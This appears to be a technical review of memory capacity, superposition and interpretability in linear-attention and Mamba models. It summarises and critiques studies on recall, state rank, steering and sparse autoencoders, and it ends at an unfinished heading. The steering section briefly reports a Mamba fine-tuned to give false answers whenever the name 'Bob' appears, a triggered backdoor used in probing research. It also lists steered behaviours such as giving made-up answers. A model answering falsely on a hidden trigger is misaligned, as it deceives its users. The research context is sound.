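The second test used 40 pairs but only 20 different keys, and the network had to return the latest value for each key. Additive writing failed because old values stay in the sum. The delta rule worked better than all the other rules tested. It also lowered the perplexity of a 90-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles from 33.0 to 31.5, while a standard transformer reached 29.6. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word.) These models read 384 tokens at a time with 32-dimensional keys, which is far beyond the limit for exact reading.

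### Recall against state size

Later benchmarks turned recall into a standard test. In multi-query associative recall, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model reads a list of key-value pairs and must then give the value for each of several keys. Results on this task correlate strongly with language-modelling performance. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) found that transformers copy text better than state-space models do, and they introduced a task in which the model looks up a number in a phonebook. These benchmarks showed that fixed-size states are a disadvantage, but not how a trained state stores the pairs or how many it can hold.

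Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, answer both questions for a simplified Mamba. It has one layer, no gates, no decay and no non-linearities. What remains is linear attention preceded by a short convolution, which lets each position see the token before it. The recall mechanism has four steps:

1. The model turns each token into an embedding of D numbers.
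2. The convolution places the embedding of the previous token beside that of the current one.
3. The layer computes a key of N numbers from the previous token and writes the current token's embedding under that key. After reading "A 6", the state therefore holds 6 under A.
4. When A appears again, the layer uses it as a query. The read returns an approximate embedding of 6, and the model outputs the token whose embedding matches best.

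With a vocabulary of V tokens, the simplest design would give each token its own dimension, so that D = N = V and no tokens interfere. A realistic model has far fewer dimensions, so its token codes must overlap. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random codes can keep every overlap below a fixed size if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the logarithm of V. Koren and colleagues compare this scheme to a hash table, which also stores items at compressed addresses.

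Koren and colleagues then checked whether trained models use this mechanism. Individual weights are not informative, since rotating an embedding and undoing the rotation in the next matrix leaves the output unchanged, so they examined products of weight matrices that such rotations don't affect. In these products, the query was compared only with the stored preceding token, and the output depended only on the token after it, as predicted. The raw state looked like noise, but multiplying it on both sides by the model's decoding matrices gave a token-by-token table in which the stored pairs were clearly visible. Without the convolution, recall failed completely.

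The capacity follows from the overlaps. Suppose the model has stored N_f pairs. An unrelated pair affects a token's score by the product of two overlaps, one between keys, with a variance of about 1/N, and one between embeddings, with a variance of about 1/D. All the pairs together contribute a variance of N_f/(ND). Even a perfect read would leave a further 1/D, because the embeddings of different tokens overlap. The correct token has to beat the highest of the other scores, which gives

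P ≈ Φ(√(ND/(aN_f + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The constant a is 1 for a single query. For several queries it is about 5/4, because the model keeps writing while it reads the questions.

For example, Koren and colleagues trained linear models with D = 150 and N = 75. With 250 pairs, the formula predicts 95% accuracy for a vocabulary of 1,000 and 77% for a vocabulary of 50,000. In the experiments, accuracy fell somewhat faster with vocabulary size than predicted. A linear read could separate at most 75 keys exactly, but the model only has to rank the right token first, as in the random networks. Schlag and colleagues found a limit close to the key dimension because they scored the squared error of the returned value.

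The number of state entries needed for reliable recall grows in proportion to the number of key-value pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. An information-theoretic argument shows that any recurrent model whose state entries have fixed precision needs at least this growth, so a better update rule could improve the constant factor but not the scaling.

Koren and colleagues plotted the accuracy of trained models with different values of D and N against the first square root in the formula, and the points lay on a single curve. Several layers behaved like one layer with a larger state. In one setting, one layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3 all reached about 38%. A full Mamba with its gates and non-linearities fitted the same curve if a was about half as large, as if it had half the crosstalk, but they chose that factor to fit the data rather than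 predicting it. They also reported the best of several training runs, which shows what a state of a given size can do rather than what training usually achieves.

There is less evidence for language models. In released Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall of random key-value pairs fell as the list of pairs grew. The largest model did best, but recall did not consistently improve with size among the smaller ones.

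### How much of the state models use

The formula assumes that keys spread over all the available dimensions. In trained language models they often don't. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, start from the fact that every row of S is a combination of keys and every column a combination of values. The rank of S, the number of independent directions it contains, therefore can't exceed the rank of either set. Since noisy data almost always have full rank, they use the effective rank instead:

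(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of S, which measure how strongly it responds along each of its main directions. Overlap between keys lowers the effective rank. A state that stores two pairs with orthogonal keys and orthogonal values of equal length has an effective rank of 2. If the keys are instead 60 degrees apart, the squared singular values are 1.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank is 1.33. Nazari and Rusch also show that a state with a low effective rank can greatly amplify small errors in the query if the correct query lies along a weak direction and the error lies along a strong one.

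A low effective rank doesn't prove that keys overlap, though. Suppose a state holds 101 pairs with orthogonal keys and orthogonal values, and one pair is ten times as strong as each of the others. The effective rank is only 2, yet every pair can be read without interference. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) uses a measure that is less sensitive to a single strong pair, the number of directions needed to retain 95% of the sum of squared singular values. For the same state, that number is 91. *SPARE* reports this number for the 192 heads of a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters and a 256 by 256 state in each head. Most heads needed far fewer than 256 directions, and the number varied widely between heads.

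Removing dimensions tests more directly whether a model needs them. Nazari and Rusch removed half of the key dimensions from trained models and then briefly fine-tuned the models. Both retrieval tests below used texts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Test | Gated DeltaNet 1.3B: full, halved | Qwen3.5 9B: full, halved |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in filler text | 81.3%, 61.9% | 100%, 100% |
| RULER, a set of long-context tasks | 38.8%, 27.5% | 93.9%, 93.6% |

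The halved Gated DeltaNet predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the original, with a perplexity of 16.3 instead of 16.8, perhaps because of the fine-tuning. Removing a random half of the dimensions gave a perplexity of 16.9. So the model can predict most words with much less state than it has, but it uses the rest for recall. The result for Qwen3.5 is harder to interpret because this model also has ordinary attention layers, which can look up earlier tokens directly. Its scores may have stayed the same because of those layers rather than because the recurrent state had unused capacity.

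Wan and colleagues kept only the directions in which the keys vary most. At a quarter of the original state size and without fine-tuning, Gated DeltaNet answered 60% of four-choice recall questions correctly, compared with 71% for the full model. When they instead deleted individual coordinates with Nazari and Rusch's method, accuracy fell to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The important directions are thus fairly few, but they don't line up with the coordinates. In such a head, keys start to interfere well before there are 256 of them.

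### Long texts and state collapse

Most texts contain many more tokens than a head has key dimensions, so a model has to forget some of them to keep working. Schlag and colleagues tested this by carrying the state through whole articles instead of resetting it every few hundred words. The additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta-rule model's was 29.4.

Researchers call this kind of breakdown on long inputs state collapse, and a larger state does not necessarily prevent it. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) attributes an inability to forget to oversized states. This can happen when the training texts fit comfortably into the state, because training then does little to teach the model to erase anything. The model therefore cannot make room effectively when it processes a longer text. Such a collapse is a failure of training, so it does not show the maximum capacity of the state.

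DeltaNet also became a practical option for larger language models in 2024, when *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) presented a fast training method. Yang and colleagues then compared models with 1.3 billion parameters on tests that hide one item in a long text and ask for it at the end:

| Model | Passkey, 8,000 tokens | Number, 4,000 tokens | Long identifier, 4,000 tokens |
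|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 98.8% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 30.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

The passkey test surrounds a passkey with repetitive filler. DeltaNet handles this well, presumably because rewriting nearly the same pairs hardly changes its state, whereas Mamba-2 loses the passkey through decay. Another test hides a number in more varied text, which keeps adding new associations that DeltaNet can't clear quickly. Gated DeltaNet can handle both tests, but even it usually fails to recall a long identifier.

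A more recent approach is to make the state much larger without increasing the computation per token. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré et al., 2026) replaces the dense key with a sparse one, so that each token updates only 64 slots of a large table. In the model with about 1.5 billion parameters, each head has 57,600 slots, and the state holds 553 million numbers, compared with 614,000 in a matching Gated DeltaNet. If tokens chose their slots at random, two tokens would share a slot only about 7% of the time. The model recalled more from long texts than Gated DeltaNet, which suggests that crowding in the state causes much of the usual shortfall in recall.

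### Stored pairs and features

Yang and colleagues describe a state that is full of information as a superposition. The interference follows the same arithmetic as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where features have fixed directions. An item in a matrix state is instead an association that has just appeared in the text, such as between a person's name and a phone number. Its key and value depend on the context, and the same pair may never occur again.

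The difference disappears in the simplified Mamba, where the code of each token is fixed. With 500 possible keys and 500 possible values, there are 250,000 possible pairs. Each is a fixed direction in a space of D × N = 11,250 dimensions, and 250 of them are active at once. This is superposition in the original sense, with pairs as the features. In a language model, keys and values come from the residual stream and can take endlessly many forms, so the possible pairs can't all be listed in advance. It might still be possible to list the components from which the model builds its keys and values.

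Overlap can also be useful in an associative memory. If a model gives similar keys to "car" and "vehicle", a question about the vehicle can retrieve what the text said about the car. The benchmarks use arbitrary pairs, so any such match is an error. They also don't test features of the whole text, such as its language. The state could hold such a feature reliably even if the model fails to recall a phone number.

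### What causes a failed recall

Overlapping keys can cause a wrong answer, but the model may also have written the item too weakly, let it decay, overwritten it or used a poor query. The type of error would help distinguish these causes. If keys overlap, the model should often return another stored value, usually one with a similar key. If the item has decayed without much interference, wrong answers should depend less on key similarity. A correct answer doesn't rule out overlap, because a model that picks the best match can be right despite heavy interference.

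Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied a case in which state capacity should not matter. Two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read the name to look up before the phonebook, so they needed to store only one phone number. Their accuracy still dropped as the phonebook grew. Marking the right entry with a single extra word more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks. With the entry marked, linear probes also found the target information in the recurrent state more reliably and at earlier layers.

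The main problem was the gate that Mamba-2 computes for each token, which sets both how strongly the token is written and how much of the old state decays. Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the ten digits of the target number from the marked run into the unmarked one. This raised accuracy nearly to that of the marked run, and the reverse swap lowered it to that of the unmarked run. Scaling up these gates was enough to give almost perfect recall. Probes on the residual stream suggest why the model doesn't raise them by itself. Without the mark, a probe could reliably identify the relevant entry only after nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. By then, the text had already passed through many of the layers that matter for storing the number.

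This rules out lack of room as the whole explanation, but overlap may still contribute. A model that doesn't identify the right entry in time will write all the entries at similar strength, and the target entry is then subject to as much crosstalk as if the question had come last. Scaling up the gates would help in that case too, because it strengthens the target relative to everything that overlaps with it.

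## Probing and editing Mamba's hidden state

In pretrained Mamba models, one study found that the recurrent states for unrelated sentences are almost identical, while others changed a model's answers by editing the state or its inputs. These findings can both be true, but neither shows whether features in the state overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists superposition in recurrent states among the questions that studies of transformers have not addressed. Papers on Mamba sometimes use "hidden state" for the residual stream or a layer's output, so it's important to check where each study took its measurements.

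### States that point the same way

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) hoped to use Mamba's state as a ready-made summary of a sentence. They kept the weights of the pretrained Mamba-130M fixed and turned each sentence into a single vector in several ways. One method averaged the 16 numbers in each channel of a layer's raw state after the last token. The others used the model's outputs at each token. They then used a small classifier with one hidden layer to predict a property of the sentence from the vector.

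| Vector | Sentiment, accuracy | Grammatical acceptability, MCC | Paraphrase, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw final state | 79.0% | 0.000 | 69.9% |
| Outputs at the end of each 32-token block | 80.5% | 0.246 | 73.0% |
| Average output over all tokens | 84.4% | 0.253 | 71.4% |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the true labels. The score was 0.000 in all three training runs. In a closer check, the classifier labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not.

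Wagh and Singh also measured the cosine similarity between states, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, it averaged 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.000044. The first eight numbers in the states for a sentence about a cat and a sentence about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. This clustering around one direction is called anisotropy. Wagh and Singh conclude that the classifier received nearly the same input for every sentence, so it could only learn to predict the more common class.

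The sentiment result contradicts this explanation. Positive and negative sentences are about equally common in that test, so a classifier with a constant input would get about 50% accuracy, but the raw state gave 79.0%. The paraphrase result is less informative, because always answering "paraphrase" is right for about 68% of pairs. Cosine similarities between raw states also had a rank correlation of 0.281 with human ratings of sentence similarity, slightly higher than the 0.236 for averaged outputs. The small differences between states therefore carry information about meaning.

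### How a shared component hides information

Suppose the state is (100, 1) for every acceptable sentence and (100, −1) for every unacceptable one, and both kinds are equally common. The cosine similarity is 1 between two states of the same kind and 0.9998 between two of different kinds. The average is 0.9999, yet the sign of the second number classifies every sentence correctly. Subtracting the average state, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

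More generally, let each state be a shared vector c plus an individual part u, with individual parts that are unrelated between sentences. The average cosine similarity is then about

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖u‖²)

A value of 0.9999 means that the individual part is about 1% as long as the shared part. 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits, so they can easily represent a difference of this size. It would be lost only if rounding or noise were about as large as the individual part.

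Subtracting the average makes a linear classifier with an offset easier to train. It doesn't change what the classifier can represent, because the offset can already cancel c. In the example, the squared size of the first coordinate is 10,000 times that of the second. Plain gradient descent needs small steps to stay stable along the first coordinate, so it learns very slowly along the second. Wagh and Singh used an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, which reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it.

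Wagh and Singh do not report centring the states, which means subtracting the average state across sentences, or whitening them, which also rescales the remaining directions to equal variance. Their classifier starts with layer normalisation, which instead subtracts the average of the numbers within each vector and divides by their standard deviation. This does not remove a pattern that all sentences share unless the pattern has the same number in every coordinate. They mention correction methods developed for transformers as future work.

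Averaging over the 16 numbers per channel probably also discarded information. The averaged vector equals Sq, where S is the layer's state and q is a query whose 16 entries are all 1/16. Mamba may never use this query. If a write's key entries average to zero, the write cancels out of the averaged vector, except for what remains because the entries decay at different rates. A probe's failure on this vector is therefore weak evidence about the other 15 dimensions of each channel.

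Wagh and Singh hypothesize, but did not test, that the shared direction comes from slow decay and from the projection that computes the key Bₜ, since the same weights process every input. The keys seem an unlikely source, because a key contributes little more than one overall factor to the averaged vector. The direction across channels depends mainly on the values, and some channels may have a large average input in any text. Adding up many writes would then strengthen the shared part. If decay is negligible, the shared part would grow in proportion to the number of tokens, while unrelated individual parts would grow only with the square root. After 100 tokens, the ratio of shared to individual parts would be ten times that of a single write.

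The measured similarity may also depend on which layer the final state came from and whether it was taken after padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts to a common length. The paper reports neither. Padding would make the last writes to the state identical for all short sentences. The similarities also vary between experiments. On the pairs with human ratings, which often have related meanings, the raw states averaged 0.9992 instead of 0.9999. Averaged outputs had a similarity of 0.9966 on those pairs but 0.453 on ten unrelated sentences.

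The outputs do better than the raw state on acceptability, and Wagh and Singh suggest that the output projection reintroduces differences between sentences. But a fixed projection can't add information that its input lacks. The extra information could come from the current token, which also affects the layer's output through a skip connection and a gate, and averaging the outputs collects this information from every token. The state may also have contained the information in a form that the model's own queries could extract.

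Anisotropy is a poor measure of superposition because a large average state can make the hidden states anisotropic whether the features that vary around it are orthogonal or overlapping. The overlaps between feature directions estimated after centring the states would be more informative.

Wagh and Singh also tried to reduce the similarity by removing half of each write's component along the current state. The average similarity stayed at 0.9999, and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.316 to 0.259. The lower correlation does not show that a shared component is necessary, because the model was not trained with the changed recurrence.

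### Steering through the state

A difference between two average states contains no shared component, because it cancels. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, used such differences to change what recurrent language models do. For each of seven behaviours, such as giving made-up answers or agreeing to be modified, they had pairs of prompts that differed in the chosen answer, A or B. They averaged the activations at the answer letter for each side and subtracted one average from the other:

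steering vector = average(behaviour present) − average(behaviour absent)

They computed one version of the vector from the residual stream and another from the recurrent state, and they call the second method state steering. In new runs, they multiplied the vector by a chosen strength, usually between −3 and 3, and added it to the same kind of activation it came from.

Steering through the residual stream moderately affected a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size, and some behaviours hardly changed. Steering the state also worked in Mamba and in RWKV-v5, a recurrent language model with a matrix state. Steering both the residual stream and the state usually had a slightly larger effect than steering only one, but a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo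 and colleagues suggest that this is because steering the residual stream already changes the state.

State steering can also influence a long text with a single edit. Paulo and colleagues computed a state vector for RWKV-v5 from one pair of instructions, one to use French and the other to write in English. They added the vector at half strength at the last token before the answer, and the model wrote a French story about dogs. Steering through the residual stream normally requires adding the vector at every generated token.

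This is good evidence that later reads respond to directions in the state, but weaker evidence about how the model stores a behaviour, because the vector can change many coordinates at once and may include anything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Researchers could use the seven vectors to test for interference by steering towards one behaviour, measuring the other six, and checking whether the side effects grow with the overlap between vectors.

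Paulo and colleagues also trained linear probes on a Mamba model that they had fine-tuned to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The probes could recover the correct answer from the residual stream, so their success doesn't show that the recurrent state contained it.

### Following names through one layer

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a more specific use of memory. A typical prompt says that Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office, and that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Lucas", the only name not repeated. Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers, gets about 96% of these prompts right.

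Several of their experiments used activation patching, with replacement values from prompts with different names. The experiments changed different parts of the model:

| Activation changed | Intervention | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream as one layer reads it | Replaced at one token | Layers 0 and 39 matter most |
| A layer's output | Set to zero | Layers 0 and 39 matter most |
| Input to a layer's convolution | Replaced at all tokens | Layers 15 and 39 are always needed to move information between tokens |
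| Input to layer 39's recurrence | Edited with averages for names | The model outputs a different name |
| Layer 39's recurrent state, and its output | Replaced | The layer's output matters only at the final token |

The third experiment started with the replacement in every layer, then restored one layer at a time, each time the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first.

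The last result suggests that layer 39's state carries names over some distance. The layer can move information between tokens only through its state or its short convolution, which reaches back three tokens. In the example, even the nearest name is four tokens before the final token. An earlier layer may have moved some of the information closer, so the experiment does not show that the state carries all of it. The convolution in layer 39 also shifts each name forward by one token before the layer writes it to the state.

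Editing the recurrence's input tests the state less directly than replacing the state itself. The key and strength of each write also depend on this input, so an edit at a name's position can change what the layer stores, where it stores it, and how strongly. Still, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could replace one name with another using simple averages, and they concluded that the layer represents names linearly. They needed different vectors for the first and second mentions of a name, which resembles the symbol-position pairs in the copying networks, with the mention serving as the role.

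They also compared each token's write with the layer's state at other times. In the examples they show, the writes for names remained visible in later states, in a pattern that depended on the name. This fits poorly with the idea that all writes go in the same direction, although the model and the measurement differ from those of Wagh and Singh. The comparison is not causal, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso advise against relying on it too heavily.

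Stored facts can be edited by changing Mamba's weights instead of editing its hidden state directly. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cite Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), who located facts in Mamba and edited them with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME adds a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix, so the new fact applies to every later text and the hidden states change as a result.

These experiments show that later computation uses information in the state, which is necessary for superposition there to matter. But none of them counted features, and a model with orthogonal features could pass all of these tests.

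### Overlap scores without definitions

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, make a more direct claim about superposition. For Mamba-130M, they report an interference score of 0.58, which they describe as mild superposition, and an effective dimensionality of 0.189. They take the low dimensionality as a sign that the model reuses a few dimensions for a larger number of features, but they give no formula for either score.

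Interference could mean the average absolute cosine similarity between feature directions. If so, 0.58 would be very high, because random directions in 768 dimensions average about 0.03. It could also be an average over correlated activations, which may rise and fall together even if the features' directions are orthogonal.

Effective dimensionality often means the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

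where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. This ratio lies between 1 and the number of dimensions, so 0.189 could only be the ratio divided by that number. Out of 768 dimensions, it would correspond to about 145. Out of the 230 dimensions of the autoencoder described below, it would correspond to about 43.

Even a well-defined participation ratio would not measure the number of features. Like the effective rank of a matrix state, it can be small just because a few features are strong. A shared component can also make it small if researchers don't centre the data. When one direction holds 99.99% of the squared length, as in Wagh and Singh's measurement, the uncentred ratio is almost exactly 1, whatever the other directions contain.

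Mohan and colleagues also found the coordinates involved in each of several facts and measured how much these sets overlap. This measure needs to be compared with chance. In the first layer, the sets for facts of the same type shared about 744 coordinates on average, which implies that each set contained about 756 of the 768 coordinates. Two random sets of that size would also share about 744, so high overlap in the early layers is not evidence of superposition. In the last layer, facts of the same type overlapped more than chance would predict, but facts of different types overlapped hardly more than chance.

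### Compressing before counting

Mohan and colleagues call their autoencoder sparse, but they use it to compress 768 dimensions to 460 and then to 230. If each output represented one feature, the autoencoder would find at most 230 features, far fewer than the 768 input dimensions, even if the original activations contained thousands of features in superposition.

They then train a dictionary of 512 atoms on the 230 outputs. There are more atoms than outputs, but 512 features could all be orthogonal in the original 768 dimensions. Even if they were, the compression would create overlap, because by the lower bound given at the beginning, at least two of 512 directions in 230 dimensions must have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 or more in absolute value.

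A dictionary can show superposition in a 768-dimensional activation only if more than 768 of its atoms represent distinct features that hold up on new data.

### A bottleneck with 590 coordinates

The main aim of Mohan and colleagues was to improve Mamba by scaling some of its activations. They define an "activation subspace" as a weighted sum over the tokens of a text:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

The weight wₜ is an estimate of token t's influence on the layer's output, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum is a single vector, and in practice each of its 768 coordinates is treated as a subspace. A coordinate is delta-sensitive, a term that refers to Mamba's step size Δₜ, if its value varies strongly across texts. In layer 20, 668 coordinates were delta-sensitive at a threshold of 0.01.

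They describe h as the recurrent state, but the activation they scaled is a single vector per token, apparently with 768 numbers. In Mamba-130M, this is the width of the residual stream and of each layer's output, while a layer's state has 24,576 numbers. The intervention therefore probably acts on a layer's output, so the results are at best indirect evidence about the state.

To choose which coordinates to scale, Mohan and colleagues set each one to zero and measured the change in next-token accuracy. They applied a factor of five to 435 coordinates whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 2%, and a factor of two to another 155 whose removal had little effect. In total, they scaled 590 of the 768 coordinates, or 77%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that information passes through a few dominant subspaces.

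They report an average improvement of 8.27% over seven models and six benchmarks. Leaving out the cases where performance didn't improve or had no room to improve raises the average to 23.0%. Several other results make these figures hard to interpret:

- Zeroing the whole delta-sensitive group raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, although most of its coordinates seemed useful when removed one at a time. Mohan and colleagues argue that the layer concentrates information too much, so that both removal and amplification can help.
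- For Mamba itself, the paper gives an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value, unless the two use different units. Another comparison shows 72.5% on IFEval with and without steering.
- Unmodified Mamba-130M scores 100% accuracy on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, with inputs cut to 256 tokens. Such a score suggests that the test did not measure what it normally measures.

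The evidence for a bottleneck also depends on how one interprets entropy, which is high when influence is spread evenly over many parameters and low when it is concentrated in a few. Layer 20 has the highest entropy in the model, which the paper interprets as a bottleneck. In their conference slides, Mohan and colleagues associate low entropy with a bottleneck and high entropy with diverse information flow, which would suggest that layer 20 is not a bottleneck.

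Scaling activations changes most of a layer's output at once and doesn't separate one feature from another, so even a reliable performance gain would provide little evidence about superposition. Scaling can still be useful if the gains also appear in other tests.

### A polysemanticity gradient that disappeared

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, withdrew a similar claim after checking their own work. They trained a six-layer Mamba on daily stock-market data, then trained SAEs on 256-dimensional activations from its layers. These activations are too small to be the full recurrent state, which has 8,192 numbers per layer. An earlier version reported that features became less polysemantic with depth, counting 251 polysemantic features in the second layer and 66 features with a single meaning in the last.

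To classify a feature, Roy and colleagues measured how often it was active in rising, falling and sideways markets. They converted the three rates into shares and computed their entropy, scaled so that equal rates give 1. They counted a feature scoring above 0.7 as polysemantic and one scoring below 0.3 as having a single meaning. Small changes can move a feature across a threshold. For example, activity rates of 10%, 4% and 1% give a score of 0.73, while 10%, 3% and 1% give 0.69.

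The more serious problem was leakage. Some of the variables that defined the market labels were also inputs to the model, and training included an extra task of predicting those labels. Together, these let a classifier using the SAE's features identify the market type with an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found.) After Roy and colleagues removed both sources, the score fell to 0.398. An SAE trained on a Mamba with random weights reached 0.364, and a simple classifier on the raw inputs reached 0.435. With only one of the two sources of leakage, the score was no higher than about 0.40.

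The gradient also disappeared. In every layer, 67 to 69 of the 1,024 SAE features were ever active, and their average entropy stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. Nearly all of them still count as polysemantic by the old threshold, but the score measures whether a feature distinguishes between the three market types. A feature that responds only to heavy trading has a single clear meaning, but it would count as polysemantic if it were active equally often in all three.

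## Sparse autoencoders on Mamba's residual stream

Most SAEs for Mamba decompose the residual stream. As Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, points out, such SAEs analyse what a layer produces and not the state that later tokens read. A Mamba layer changes the residual stream r by

r′ = r + W(y ⊙ g)

where y is what the layer reads from its state (plus a direct contribution from the current token), g is a gate, and W is a learned matrix. The layer computes its query and its gate from its input, so at any one token the route from the state to r′ is a linear map. In Mamba-130M, it maps 24,576 numbers to 768. At least 23,808 independent directions of the state therefore have no effect on the layer's output at that token, and an SAE trained on r′ can't detect anything stored along them.

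The residual stream also contains the current token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so an SAE atom may represent the current token without using any memory.

### Matching atoms between Mamba and a transformer

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. Both models have a residual stream of 768 numbers, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 atoms on the residual stream after each of Mamba's 24 layers and each of Pythia's 12.

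The two models use unrelated coordinate systems, so comparing the directions of their atoms would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues instead compared when the atoms are active. They ran both models on a million tokens and searched all layers of Mamba for the best match to each Pythia atom i:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(pᵢ, mⱼ)

Here pᵢ and mⱼ are the activations of a Pythia atom and a Mamba atom on every token, and corr is the Pearson correlation. Because the search covers about 590,000 Mamba atoms, the best match can have a high correlation by chance. To estimate this effect, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random SAEs that had the same number of atoms and the same sparsity. The average correlation was then almost certainly below 0.2. The average for real atoms was 0.681, compared with 0.291 for individual neurons in the two models.

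They also measured how well atoms match when the architecture stays the same. They compared two Pythia models trained with different random seeds, and two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia.

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythias | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Twice as many atoms | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SAEs that keep only the k largest activities | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
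| Computer code as the test text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

Changing the architecture lowers the average by only 0.03 to 0.06 compared with changing the seed. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates. More than 60% of Pythia atoms matched a Mamba atom about as well as one in the second Pythia, with a difference below 0.05. Matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so an atom in layer 5 of Pythia usually matched one around layer 10 of Mamba. Searching from Mamba to Pythia gave a higher average of 0.74, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba having more layers with simple features. RWKV matched Pythia less well, with averages of 0.61 and 0.49 in the two directions.

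More than a quarter of Pythia atoms had a match above 0.95, but these were mostly atoms for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Both models can get such features directly from the token's embedding, so the best matches are the least informative about memory. Training an SAE on a Mamba with random weights would show how much of the similarity comes from token identity alone. The random SAEs in the baseline are a weaker control for this because they weren't trained to pick out individual tokens.

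More complex atoms mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two atoms may respond to the same theme but prefer different examples of it, so a moderate correlation doesn't show that a feature is missing from one model. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. They used GPT-4o to rate how complex each atom was, and simpler atoms matched better. But its ratings explained only 29% of the variance in human experts' ratings of 64 atoms.

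### Writing a pair one token late

Wang and colleagues also studied Mamba's state directly, using an induction task. The model reads a text in which token B follows token A, and it should predict B when A appears again. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets the replaced activation affect the output only along chosen routes. They took the replacement activation from a run in which one of the two tokens was different.

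Replacing the state just before the second A had by far the largest effect in layer 17 (counting from zero). The next table shows how much each replacement in this layer changed B's logit, the model's score for B before it converts scores to probabilities. The ranges cover distances of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As.

| Activation replaced in layer 17 | Token that differs | Change in B's logit |
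|---|---|---|
| State just before the second A | B | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Input to the recurrence at the first A or at B | B | About 0 |
| Input to the recurrence one token after B | B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to the convolution at B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to the convolution at the first A | A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

The layer's short convolution combines A and B one token after B, and the layer writes the pair to its state only after that. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one pattern. The same pattern appeared when Mamba-130M had to name the recipient in a sentence. Information about each name entered the recurrence one token late, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in Mamba-370M.

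The reason for the delay is unknown. At token B, the convolution's input already includes both A and B, and the simplified Mamba that Koren and colleagues analysed writes the pair at that point. The delay matters when relating SAE atoms to the state, because an atom active at one token may correspond to a write at the next. In a layer with this pattern, a probe on the state at the last word of a sentence could also miss that word.

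Layer 17's effect was about as large at a distance of 128 tokens as at 8, so the stored pair hardly decays over this range. This doesn't mean that it is free of interference. If the state is S = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and the two runs differ only in the value stored for one pair, v or v′, then the difference between their reads is

(v − v′)(k · q)

All the other pairs contribute equally to both reads, so they cancel out. Patching can therefore show a stored pair's effect clearly even if the actual read contains a lot of crosstalk.

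### A claim of 99.98% alignment

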